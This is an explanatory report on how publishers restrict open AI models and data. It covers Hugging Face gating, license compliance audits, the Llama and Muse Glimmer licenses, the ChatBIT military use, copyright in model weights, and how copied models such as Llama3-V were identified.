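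Another approach is to control the training data. The developers of Evo 2, an open DNA model from 2025, left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, hoping to make the model bad at designing them. Other researchers showed that further training on virus sequences could restore some of that ability. Those sequences were already public, so anyone with the skills and computing power could do the same.

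In February 2026 a group of scientists proposed in *Science* that governments sort new pathogen data into five biosecurity levels, modeled on those for laboratories. More than 100 researchers endorsed the idea. Nearly all biological data would stay open. The strictest rules would apply to experimental results that link changes in a virus to properties such as how easily it spreads between people. Approved researchers would work with these data in secure computing environments, where they could train a model without taking the data away.

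Restricting access to training data could work better than guarding a finished model. A competitor could copy AlphaFold 3 because the structures it learned from were public. But only a few specialized laboratories can safely measure how mutations change a dangerous virus, so outsiders can't easily recreate those measurements if the laboratories never publish them openly. Restricting the data would do little about results already in journals, and it could slow down scientists who need the data to design vaccines.

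Scientists whose applications reviewers rejected would also need a more independent appeal than the one GISAID gave Outbreak.info's developer, and a quick answer during an outbreak.

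## Gated downloads on Hugging Face and what becomes of the licenses

Meta and Google DeepMind ran their own application processes for LLaMA and AlphaFold 3. Developers who don't want to build one can use Hugging Face's. The site hosts over 2 million models, according to its *Hub documentation*. New models are open to everyone by default, but a publisher can put a model in a gated repository, where users must identify themselves and accept terms before downloading the files.

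### Getting through the gate

According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, the publisher turns on access requests in the model's settings and chooses automatic or manual approval. Under automatic approval, the default, anyone with an account gets access by clicking a button. Under manual approval, users wait until the publisher accepts or rejects their requests.

The publisher can write the message above the button and add questions to the form. Hugging Face's sample form has fields for the user's company, country and purpose, and a checkbox to promise noncommercial use.

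Suppose a doctoral student who wants a gated model logs in, opens the model's page in her browser, fills in the form and agrees to share her username and email address with the publisher. If approval is automatic, she can download the files immediately. To download them with a program on her university's computers, she gives the program an access token, a string of characters that identifies her account. A labmate who copied the token could download the model too, and the publisher would have only the student's name on its list.

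Publishers can also take applications elsewhere and use a script to approve users on Hugging Face. When Meta first released Llama 2, users had to apply on Meta's website. Other publishers approve users after receiving payment.

Manual approval can frustrate users. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on Hugging Face, counted 85 about getting permission to use a model and 61 about calling a model from code. A rejected user can't submit another request but can write to the publisher. In hallowheart's *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, for example, a user from the Harbin Institute of Technology asked Meta to reconsider a rejection and said the model was for academic robotics research. The post gives no reason for the rejection. It may have been because the US government has restricted exports to that university since 2020, but an incomplete form could also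 have been the cause.

### What the publisher learns

The publisher can download a list of everyone who has requested access. It contains each person's username, the name on their account, their email address, the time of the request and its status. The publisher can also see the answers to any extra questions.

Users supply nearly all of this themselves, and Hugging Face's guide describes no identity check. Someone could invent a company, pick the wrong country and tick the noncommercial box while planning to sell a product. A publisher who approves requests manually could at least check whether an email address belongs to a university, as Meta did for OPT-175B, but automatic approval leaves no time for that.

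Hugging Face grants access to individuals, not organizations. If an engineer clicks "agree" at work, the publisher may not know whether she accepted for herself or for her employer, or whether she had authority to bind the company.

The click is still useful as evidence of a contract. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that US courts have been skeptical of terms that a website merely links to. With a gate, the publisher can show that a particular account agreed before downloading, although it may struggle to find the person behind the account.

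### Excluding the European Union

A publisher can block users in the European Union by adding one line to the model's metadata. Hugging Face uses each user's IP address to guess their location. The block works only if the model is already gated.

The setting checks the location of the connection, so it can misjudge where a user is based. An American on vacation in Paris would be blocked, and a French company could get through by routing its traffic through a server in New York. A license that excludes people or companies based in the EU, as some of Meta's Llama licenses do, would allow the American and exclude the French company. The setting stops people who don't know about the exclusion or don't care enough to get around it, and it lets the publisher show that it tried to enforce the exclusion.

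### Tracing and revoking a copy

Every approved user of a gated repository downloads the same files. For each large file, Hugging Face displays a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, which lets users confirm that they have an exact copy. If the weights later appear on a file-sharing site, the publisher can use the checksum to work out which release they came from, but not who leaked them.

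The list of approved users helps trace a leak only if the leak happens early, when few people have access. To mark copies on Hugging Face as GISAID marked its data feed, a publisher would have to make a slightly different version of the weights for each recipient and put each one in its own repository. For a 140-gigabyte model and 1,000 recipients, that would mean up to 140 terabytes of files. Marking copies this way might be worthwhile for a dozen early testers.

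Publishers can revoke anyone's access at any time, without notice. The user then can't download the files again or get later versions from that page, but copies already on the user's computers keep working. Other companies may also hold copies for the user. In its guide *deploy gated model*, the cloud provider Exoscale tells customers to supply a Hugging Face token when they import a gated model. Exoscale then runs the model from its own stored copy and no longer needs the customer's access to the original page.

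Revocation would therefore cause the most trouble for users whose programs download the model afresh every time they start.

### How many models are gated

There doesn't seem to be a public count of gated repositories, and the best available figure is their share of downloads. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) sampled the 200 most downloaded models in each week from June 2020 to August 2025, a total of 2,875 models that accounted for about half of all downloads. Human annotators recorded whether each model was gated. Gated models received about 3.6 percent of the sample's downloads in 2025, up from practically none before 2023.

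That is a small share, but it includes Meta's Llama models, from which many other models are derived. The figure also doesn't measure how common gates are among the hundreds of thousands of models that few people download.

Users can sometimes avoid a gate by finding an ungated copy uploaded by someone else. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user complained that requests for access to several Llama models had gone unanswered, and another suggested looking for ungated versions from a different uploader.

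How often this happens is unknown, but repackaged models are popular. Longpre and colleagues found that three organizations that mostly convert other developers' models into more convenient formats received over 22 percent of downloads of models less than a year old. A compressed version of one of Meta's Llama 3.2 models was among the ten most downloaded. Researchers could estimate how many gated models have ungated copies, because Hugging Face's public data show whether a model is gated and often which model it was made from.

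Whether an ungated copy is a breach depends on the license. AlphaFold 3's terms forbid recipients to share the weights outside their organization, so posting them would clearly break the contract. Llama's licenses allow redistribution on certain conditions, and someone who meets those conditions can post a copy without a gate. Meta can then learn from its own gate who requested the model there, but not who else has it.

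### Asking Hugging Face to remove a model

If a copy breaks the terms, the publisher's quickest remedy is usually to ask Hugging Face to take it down. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright owner sends the host a notice that identifies the protected work and the offending file. A host that removes the file promptly is generally protected from liability. The uploader can answer with a counter-notice, and the host has to restore the file 10 to 14 business days later unless the owner goes to court.

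Hugging Face doesn't always remove a model as soon as someone complains. In the LLaMA case, it first asked both sides to explain themselves publicly. An uploader can also challenge a copyright notice about model weights, because breaking a license doesn't justify the notice if they aren't protected by copyright.

Owners of books have a much clearer claim. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library. The dataset circulated under a permissive license that its packagers had no right to grant. A Danish group representing copyright holders forced its withdrawal in 2023, but developers had already trained several models on it.

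Hugging Face can also act under its own rules, without a copyright claim. In June 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from a message board notorious for racism. People who had already downloaded the model kept their copies, and other copies remained available elsewhere.

### Which licenses the models have

Most models with a license have a permissive one, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which mainly requires anyone who redistributes the model to keep the license text and copyright notices. Other models have licenses with an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses such as surveillance or writing malware.

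*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, almost 650,000 of which had licenses. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) made a similar count. Chae and colleagues looked only at the 500 most downloaded models, and Longpre and colleagues weighted their sample by downloads.

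| Source | Sample | Permissive or open source | With use restrictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McDuff and colleagues | About 650,000 licensed models, 2025 | 61.5% | 12.1% |
| Jewitt and colleagues | 605,367 models with license tags, April 2025 | 62.8% | 19.0% |
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads of popular models, 2025 | 55.1% | 9.7% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded models, January 2026 | 61.4% | 21.2% |

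The permissive shares are similar, but the shares with use restrictions differ more, partly because the researchers categorized licenses differently. Jewitt and colleagues, for example, use a broad category of machine-learning licenses, which often restrict how people may use the model.

The first two rows also leave out models with no license, which make up most of the site. If 12.1 percent of 650,000 models have use restrictions, that is about 79,000, or less than 5 percent of the 1.7 million models that McDuff and colleagues examined. But many of the unlicensed models are experiments that hardly anyone uses, so the top 500 are a better guide to what users encounter.

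Alibaba's Qwen models, which make up 19.2 percent of the top 500, are hard to classify. Most have an Apache license, but Alibaba has also published a usage policy that neither the license nor the models' pages mention. Chae and colleagues didn't count this policy, which would have raised the share of models with a use policy from about 21 to 40 percent. Leaving it out seems right, because someone who downloads Qwen under the Apache license could reasonably say they never agreed to anything else.

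### Licenses in applications

A license that forbids certain uses of a model can work only if people who build on the model know about the license. In a 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues tested whether developers keep a model's restrictive license terms when they use the model in software.

They collected data on 1.6 million models but searched GitHub for the names of only 9,112, all with more than 20 likes. Then they analyzed the code to make sure that it loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. This confirmed that 6,999 models were in use across about 140,000 software projects. They used a scanner to identify each project's license and compared it with the model's.

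The researchers knew the licenses of both the model and the project in 362,424 links between the two. Under the researchers' rules, the project's license conflicted with the model's in 128,568 of these links (35.5 percent). In 85 percent of the conflicts, the model had a machine-learning license and the project had a permissive one.

The conflict rate depends heavily on the choice of rules. Under the European Union's license compatibility table, it was 3.2 percent. That is probably too low, because the table was written for ordinary software and doesn't cover restrictions on how people use a model. But 35.5 percent is probably too high as an estimate of how many projects break a license.

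The researchers' rules require an application to include the model's terms, even if the application's code has a different license. But many of these projects probably don't contain the model. Their code contains only the model's name, and whoever runs the program downloads the weights from Hugging Face. The developer can put an MIT license on the code he wrote without claiming that it covers the model. If the model is gated, everyone who runs the program needs a token from an approved account. A developer who ships the weights with his program has a weaker excuse, because his users may see only the MIT license.

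### The July 2026 audit

In *Don't Trust the Label*, published in July 2026, Jewitt and colleagues traced licenses from training datasets to models, and from those models to applications. They found 232,270 such chains. In 62.3 percent of them, at least one of the dataset, model and application had no declared license.

In the 87,639 chains where all three had a recognizable license, when the model had a machine-learning license, the application also had one in only 4.2 percent of cases and had a permissive license in 77.9 percent. StarCoder, a model for writing code, has a license with use restrictions, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and declared a recognizable license had dropped that kind of license.

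The 4.2 percent is a share of chains, not of applications. An application that uses a model trained on ten datasets appears in ten chains, so models with many listed datasets count more. Only about 7 percent of models on Hugging Face name their training data, and the sample is limited to those. The 2025 audit, which used a different sample, found that machine-learning licenses were kept in only 0.4 percent of cases. Both figures are low enough to make it hard to doubt that developers rarely put a model's restrictive license on their own software.

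Neither figure measures how often people use a model for something its license forbids. If a student built a harmless spelling game with StarCoder and labeled it MIT, the audit would count the license as lost. It would count the license as preserved if a company copied it into a project and then used the model for surveillance. The most worrying uses may not be on GitHub, since a company or criminal can keep the code private.

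McDuff and colleagues also note that software can scan code to find out which model a program uses, but is much worse at finding out what people do with the program. They suggest better ways for the public to report violations, and watermarks that would link output to the model that produced it. A watermark might show that a fake news article came from a certain model, but the model's publisher would still have to find out who had run the model.

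Jewitt and colleagues advise rights holders who need compliance to back up their licenses with contracts or gated access. A gate would at least make the first user look at the terms, but it wouldn't show them to people who use that person's application unless they also had to go through the gate.

### Licenses on derivative models

The evidence is stronger for derivatives such as fine-tuned models, which developers make by training an existing model further. A fine-tuned model usually contains an altered version of the original weights, so its developer can't claim to be sharing only their own code.

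In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) compared the licenses of 320,065 pairs of models on Hugging Face in which one model was derived from the other. The licenses differed in 15 percent of pairs, and the changes tended to be from restrictive licenses to looser ones. Models derived from Google's Gemma, for example, most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, though Gemma's license required anyone who passed on a derivative to include a copy of that license.

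Someone who downloads one of these derivatives may not know that Google imposed any conditions. Because a contract generally binds only its parties (the doctrine of privity), Google's contract claim would be against the person who changed the license, if Google could identify them.

Some of the changes may be innocent, however. The researchers compared license labels in the models' metadata, and an uploader could pick "MIT" from a menu but still include Google's agreement among the files. A model's owner can also release a new version under looser terms.

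### Missing license files

Even permissive licenses have a few conditions, and in February 2026 another audit tested whether people meet them. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 4,077 models labeled with a permissive license (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). They downloaded the files most likely to contain the license text and copyright notice and ran them through a license scanner.

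Only 4.2 percent of the models came with the full text of their license. (This matches the July figure by coincidence, because the two audits measured different things.) Both the text and a copyright notice came with 3.2 percent of the models, compared with 74.2 percent of the applications on GitHub. Among 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most followed organizations on Hugging Face, only seven had both.

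The design of the two sites probably explains much of the difference. GitHub users expect a project to include a file named LICENSE, while Hugging Face publishers can enter only the license's name at the top of the model's description. Users can't pass on a notice that the publisher never supplied. But even when the publisher supplied everything, only 121 of 2,104 links to applications, or 5.75 percent, preserved the model's copyright notice.

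The researchers warn that a missing license text could leave users exposed to copyright claims. The risk seems small in most cases, because a publisher who labeled a model MIT would have trouble suing someone who relied on the label. The missing texts suggest that many people who publish and reuse models pay little attention to license terms, even ones that are easy to follow. They can't be evidence of forbidden uses, because permissive licenses don't forbid particular uses.

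### Telling developers about the conflict

Developers might fix these problems if told about them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, found at least one license conflict in 52 percent of the chains they examined, though they defined conflicts broadly, counting missing licenses and small differences between MIT and Apache 2.0. They reported 60 conflicts to the developers responsible, who confirmed 11 and had fixed eight by the time of publication.

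Some of the other 49 reports may have been mistaken, and some developers may have ignored or not yet read the reports they received. Wang and colleagues also found that half of the license discussions about language models on Hugging Face were still unresolved after two years, whereas developers on GitHub closed 61 percent of theirs within a day. A publisher who asks for a correction on Hugging Face may therefore wait a long time for an answer.

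## The Llama license: excluded users, forbidden uses and enforcement in law

After LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta stopped vetting recipients one by one and relied on a license instead. The license for Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, lets almost anyone use, change and redistribute the model for free, including for commercial purposes. But it excludes two groups of developers, requires users to give credit and forbids a long list of uses.

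### Who may use Llama 4

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) requires a company to get separate permission if it and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the model's release. Meta can refuse at its sole discretion. The clause dates from the Llama 2 license, and Fortune (2023) described it then as a move to lock out rivals.

The user limit applies only to a company's user count in March 2025. A company with 5 million users that month could grow to a billion and keep using Llama 4, though it might need permission for a later model. The clause also doesn't apply to a company that receives Llama 4 inside a finished product, so even a very large company could buy software with the model built in. Meta can enforce this rule fairly easily because few companies are over the limit.

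The second exclusion, in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), withholds rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. Both Llama 4 models Meta released, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal, so in practice the exclusion covers all of Llama 4. Meta had said in 2024 that European regulation was too unpredictable for it to release multimodal models there.

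Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains how the exclusion works. A programmer in Berlin can use Llama 4 at her job for a Texas company, but not for a hobby project at home. The Texas company can also sell Europeans a product that contains the model, though a Berlin company can't build the same product.

### Credit, names and forbidden uses

Anyone who distributes Llama 4, or a product containing it, has to include the license and prominently display the words "Built with Llama". Meta considers the words prominent enough if they appear in the first few sentences of an "about" page, but not if they appear on the last page of a four-page article.

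If a developer trains another model on Llama 4's output and distributes it, the new model's name must begin with "Llama", even if it contains none of Llama's weights. The licenses for Llama 2 and 3 banned this kind of training, but Meta has allowed it since Llama 3.1, provided the name follows this rule.

The acceptable use policy forbids malware, fraud, harassment, spam, weapons development, espionage and military use, among many other things. Users also promise not to let others use the model for these purposes. Some of the bans affect ordinary businesses. For example, an electric company can't use Llama to manage a city's power grid, though it could use the model to write job advertisements.

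Meta can end the license after any breach, and the user must then delete the model, unlike under the first LLaMA license. The Llama 4 license also ends if the user sues anyone, claiming that the model infringes the user's intellectual property. California law applies, and only California courts can hear disputes.

The policy gives an email address for reporting forbidden or unlicensed uses. Meta needs these reports because, as it acknowledges, it can't see what people type into a downloaded model or what the model answers.

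### Muse Glimmer drops these terms

On August 10, 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that runs on a powerful home computer. It uses the Apache 2.0 license, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

| | Llama 4 | Muse Glimmer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies with over 700 million users | Need Meta's permission | Same rights as everyone |
| Developers based in the EU | No rights to multimodal models | Same rights as everyone |
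| Credit | License, notice and "Built with Llama" | License and existing notices |
| Models trained on its output | Name must begin with "Llama" | No naming rule |
| Military use | Forbidden unless Meta makes an exception | The license has no ban |
| Grounds for ending the license | Any breach | No general clause, but patent rights end if the user files a patent suit over the model |

The description that accompanies Meta's files, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, also links to a usage policy. Chae and colleagues argue that such a policy conflicts with Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights without conditions on use. Meta would have the same trouble enforcing its policy as Alibaba would have enforcing the one for Qwen.

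Meta had commercial reasons to loosen its terms. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) describes the release as an attempt to win back developers from Chinese competitors. Meta also judged that Muse Glimmer posed at most a moderate risk. It offers Muse Spark, a more capable model, through its own servers, where it can cut off a customer who breaks the rules.

### ChatBIT

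On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). Reuters's source was an academic paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of which were under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had trained the model further on about 100,000 military dialogue records so that it could process intelligence and answer questions. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions.

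*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) analyzed the paper and several others on the same day. The ChatBIT researchers had named Llama in print, so nobody had to trace the model. If they had kept their work secret, Meta would probably never have learned of it.

ChatBIT may not have been very useful. It outscored Vicuna-13B, another Llama derivative, on BLEU and ROUGE, which largely measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model*, in Tom's Hardware, credited ChatBIT in its headline with about 90 percent of GPT-4's performance, but Cheung attributes that figure to Vicuna. Reuters couldn't confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the researchers didn't say whether anyone had put it into service.

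Some other papers described work closer to combat. Researchers at AVIC, a state aerospace company, used Llama 2 to plan the jamming of enemy radar. In their simulation, the model raised the score for jamming strategies by about 25 to 31 percent.

Accounts differ on which model the ChatBIT team used. Reuters and RSIS (2025), a research school in Singapore, name Llama 2 13B. But Reuters dates the model to February 2023, when Meta released the first LLaMA. Cheung says the model was trained on one trillion tokens (pieces of words), which also matches the first LLaMA, since Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion.

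Both licenses banned military use, but the difference matters legally because Meta approved recipients of the first LLaMA individually. The researchers could easily have used a leaked copy without agreeing to any terms. To enforce the ban, Meta would then have had to rely on copyright or on the clause that bound anyone who used the software.

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research, called the project's 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean". Tom's Hardware reported that Meta also dismissed the model as outdated. None of these responses included a lawsuit or a notice ending anyone's license.

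A notice would have done little anyway, because a California court that ordered the researchers to delete their copies would have had no practical way to make a Chinese military institute obey. Cheung called the license's restrictions "paper tigers".

Three days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to the US military. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named 14 companies, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, that would help bring it to government agencies. One of the companies, Scale AI, was adapting Llama to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meta also offered the models to agencies in the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Mobile World Live.

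The ChatBIT story probably didn't cause this decision, since Meta could hardly have recruited 14 companies over a weekend. Deccan Herald described the decision as an exception to the acceptable use policy. The Llama 4 policy still banned military use five months later, and Meta considers requests for exceptions case by case. In effect, Meta decides which armed forces may use Llama, but it can't stop those willing to use it without permission.

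### Can anyone own model weights?

Suppose Meta sues someone in California for using Llama 4 for a forbidden purpose. Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that Meta might lose even if the facts were clear.

A license is permission to do something that the owner could otherwise prevent. The Llama 4 license grants rights under whatever intellectual property Meta has in the model. If Meta has no copyright in the weights, users don't need its permission to copy them, so the EU exclusion would be weak against a Berlin company that got the weights from a third party.

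US copyright protects original expression by a human author and excludes procedures and systems. Engineers design a model and choose its training data, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up its weights. Those numbers work as a procedure for turning an input into an output. Henderson and Lemley conclude that copyright probably doesn't cover the weights.

Developers can argue that copyright protects the weights because engineers shape them through many choices about data and training. A court would have to decide whether those choices amount to authorship. Developers can also point out that copyright protects compiled software, even though a machine produces the compiled file. This argument is weaker because a compiler translates a program that somebody wrote, and no human-written version of the weights exists.

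Recent rulings bear on this question but don't settle it. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court held in March 2025 that US copyright requires a human author. Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the sole author of a picture. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal a year after the ruling. The case left open how much a person has to contribute. An AI company would also differ from Thaler in naming its engineers as the authors.

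Two European courts considered whether weights contain copies of other people's work. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion weren't an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the weights didn't store the photographs. A week later, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorized. Neither court decided whether a developer owns the weights it has trained.

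In June 2025 a federal judge in California rejected a claim by 13 authors that Meta had infringed their copyrights by training Llama on their books, finding that the training was fair use on the evidence before him. The ruling protects Meta from those authors' claim, but it doesn't give Meta a copyright to use against people who copy Llama.

### Suing on the contract alone

Meta could still sue for breach of contract, as ProCD did over phone listings that may not have been protected by copyright. Henderson and Lemley object that such a claim may be preempted, because contract claims arise under state law and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are too similar to copyright.

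Judge Easterbrook allowed ProCD's claim because a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the parties to it. Other courts have been less willing to allow such claims. The lyrics website Genius suspected Google of copying its transcriptions, which its terms of service forbade. It mixed straight and curly apostrophes in its lyrics so that they spelled "red handed" in Morse code, and the pattern appeared in Google's search results. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York nevertheless held that copyright law preempted Genius's contract claim, because Genius was trying to stop people from copying lyrics it didn't own.

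Under that reasoning, Llama's conditions on copying and redistribution are the least likely to be enforceable. The ban on military use has a better chance because it concerns what people do with the model, and copyright doesn't normally distinguish between civilian and military purposes. Henderson and Lemley also think rules against harmful use are stronger than rules against building a competing model, which antitrust law may invalidate.

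The choice of California doesn't clearly help Meta. In 2024 a federal judge there dismissed contract claims by the social network X against a company that had copied public posts. He reasoned that X was trying to create its own version of copyright in material that belonged to its users. His decision doesn't bind other judges, and unlike X, Meta could point out that it made the weights itself.

Meta has a good answer to the objection that it has no contract. People who download Llama 4 from Meta click "I Accept", and US courts usually enforce agreements made this way. But the click only proves that the user agreed, so it doesn't solve the preemption problem.

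Like the first LLaMA license, this one also claims to bind anyone who uses the model, even if they never clicked to accept the terms. That claim is much weaker than one based on a click. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), an appeals court refused to bind people who had downloaded free software from a page where they could find the terms only by scrolling past the download button. The same reasoning could protect someone who gets Llama from a copy posted without its license.

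The license is even less able to bind people who use only a model's output. For example, a company that trains its own model on Llama-written essays it finds online can call that model whatever it likes.

### Open-source cases and trade secrets

A case about open-source software is a more encouraging precedent for Meta. Robert Jacobsen gave away a program for controlling model trains, under a license that required credit. A competitor copied parts of it without giving credit. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that Jacobsen could sue for copyright infringement even though he charged nothing for the program.

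The ruling in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* helps a licensor show a loss on something it gave away for free. But Jacobsen had written his code, so he had a copyright to enforce. Copyright also protects the code and documentation that come with Llama 4, but a user can avoid using them. Henderson and Lemley point out that someone who has the weights can usually write new software to run them.

Trade secret law doesn't require a human author. It can also apply to people who never signed anything, if they knew or should have known that someone had obtained the secret improperly. Mistral might have used it against people who spread its leaked Miqu model. But the law protects only information that is kept secret, and Meta lets the public download Llama 4.

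### Law outside the United States

Whether copying weights infringes copyright generally depends on the law of the country where the copying happens. British law gives copyright in some computer-generated works to the person who arranged for their creation, which would suit AI developers. But it is unclear whether weights qualify, and the British government has considered abolishing this protection.

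European law leaves more room for contractual restrictions. In a 2015 case between the airline Ryanair and a website that copied its flight data, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU database law doesn't prevent a company from restricting the use of a database by contract, even if the database has no copyright or other special protection. This is nearly the opposite of the Genius decision, so a European court might be more willing to enforce Llama's terms, if Meta could get around its own clause sending disputes to California.

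A 2025 Chinese case comes closest to protecting weights directly. Douyin, TikTok's sister app in China, had trained a model that turned people's faces into cartoons, and a rival app offered a very similar filter. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court found that the rival had copied the model's structure and weights, and ruled for Douyin under unfair competition law. Meta could cite this case against a Chinese company that sold a copy of Llama, but it would be less useful against ChatBIT's developers, who weren't competing with Meta for customers.

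### Developers rarely sue

Developers have seldom tried these arguments, so we know little about how they would fare. When Henderson and Lemley wrote in December 2024, companies had suspended some users' accounts, but no developer had sought damages or an injunction for breach of its model's terms. Cost doesn't fully explain this, since some of these companies are among the largest in the world.

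People had used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent, which its terms prohibited. The San Francisco city attorney sued websites over such images in August 2024, but no developer did.

Developers have been more willing to ask for takedowns, as Meta did after the LLaMA leak. In October 2022 Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, which Runway had posted. Runway had helped develop the model and said it had the right to release it. Stability soon withdrew its request, so the dispute didn't settle who owned the weights.

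A company that runs a model on its own servers has more legal options. In December 2024 Microsoft sued people who had used stolen credentials to make its AI service produce forbidden images. It could accuse them of breaking into its computers, partly under a federal computer fraud law. Meta can't make that claim against someone who runs Llama on his own machine.

### Writing the rules into law

Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses directly. The US Take It Down Act did this for one such use in May 2025, making it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. It applies to anyone who publishes such an image, regardless of which model they used or which license they accepted.

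California has instead tried to strengthen the licenses. Its AI Transparency Act requires certain developers to build hidden markers into AI-generated content and to make licensees keep that feature. A developer must revoke the license within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled the feature, and the licensee then has a legal duty to stop using the system. This duty comes from the statute, so it may be enforceable even where the license is a weak contract.

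## Recognizing a licensed model under another name

On May 29, 2024, two Stanford undergraduates and a graduate of the University of Southern California announced Llama3-V, an AI model that could answer questions about images. Within days, a Hugging Face user called pzc163 posted a thread on the site accusing them of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 (MiniCPM), a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The thread includes the developers' replies.

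Llama3-V had the same structure and configuration as MiniCPM, with some variables renamed. It also had the same tokenizer, the part of the model that splits text into pieces, including special symbols that MiniCPM's developers had only just defined. The students suggested that the tokenizer came from an older MiniCPM model, but pzc163 compared the files and found that the older model's tokenizer was completely different.

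MiniCPM's developers then found that Llama3-V's weights ran in their own code once they had changed the names. They also tested whether Llama3-V could read the Tsinghua bamboo slips, Chinese texts from the Warring States period (475–221 BC). They had trained MiniCPM to do this but had never announced it. The team had spent months scanning and labeling the characters and hadn't published them, according to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024).

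On about 1,000 images of these characters, Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave the same answer 87 percent of the time. No other pair of Llama 3-based models in the test ever agreed. Llama3-V misread 236 images and MiniCPM misread 194, including 182 that both misread. If there were exactly 1,000 images, both models read 752 correctly, so to reach 87 percent they must have given the same wrong answer on about 118 of the 182. Two models without a common source may both misread a faded character, but they are much less likely to give the same wrong answer.

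The students deleted pzc163's complaint from their GitHub page and hid the model on Hugging Face. The evidence remained available because people had already downloaded the model several thousand times, and MiniCPM's developers posted a copy for others to check.

Two of the three authors apologized and admitted failing to credit the Chinese researchers, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024). In South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*, the two concede only that "our architecture is very similar", which is less than the evidence called for. China Daily reported that they took down all references to the model and that the third author made his X account private. Christopher Manning of Stanford's AI laboratory called faking it "an ignoble product of Silicon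 Valley" in Yicai Global's *Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code*. No lawsuit is publicly known.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes software for programmers, launched a coding model called Composer 2. The company didn't mention at launch that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Users spotted references to Kimi and pressed Cursor for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Cursor confirmed that it had used Kimi, but said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2.

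BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* reports that Moonshot staff had tested Composer 2's tokenizer and found it identical to Kimi's. The match was a good reason to ask whether Composer 2 was built on Kimi, but it would be weak evidence alone, because a developer can borrow a tokenizer and still train its own weights from scratch.

According to *Cursor’s Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained*, Kimi K2.5's modified MIT license requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". Cursor's reported revenue is over $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, which is about eight times the limit. Moonshot employees accused Cursor of a violation but later deleted their posts.

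On March 20, Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The terms of the partnership aren't public, so we don't know whether they waived the rule about displaying the name. People had correctly recognized the model as Kimi, but they couldn't tell from the public license alone whether Cursor had broken a contract.

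### Comparing the weights

Neither Llama3-V's developers nor Cursor hid the original model very well. Researchers have developed three kinds of tests that don't depend on a leftover name or symbol.

| Method | What the tester needs |
| --- | --- |
| Comparing weights | The weights of both models |
| Comparing answers | The original model, some unrelated models and a way to question the suspect product |
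| Planting a secret response | Control of the original before its release and a way to question the suspect product |

A language model starts with random weights, which training then adjusts. Two models that start with different weights end up with different weights even if they are trained on the same text. But a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to the original's.

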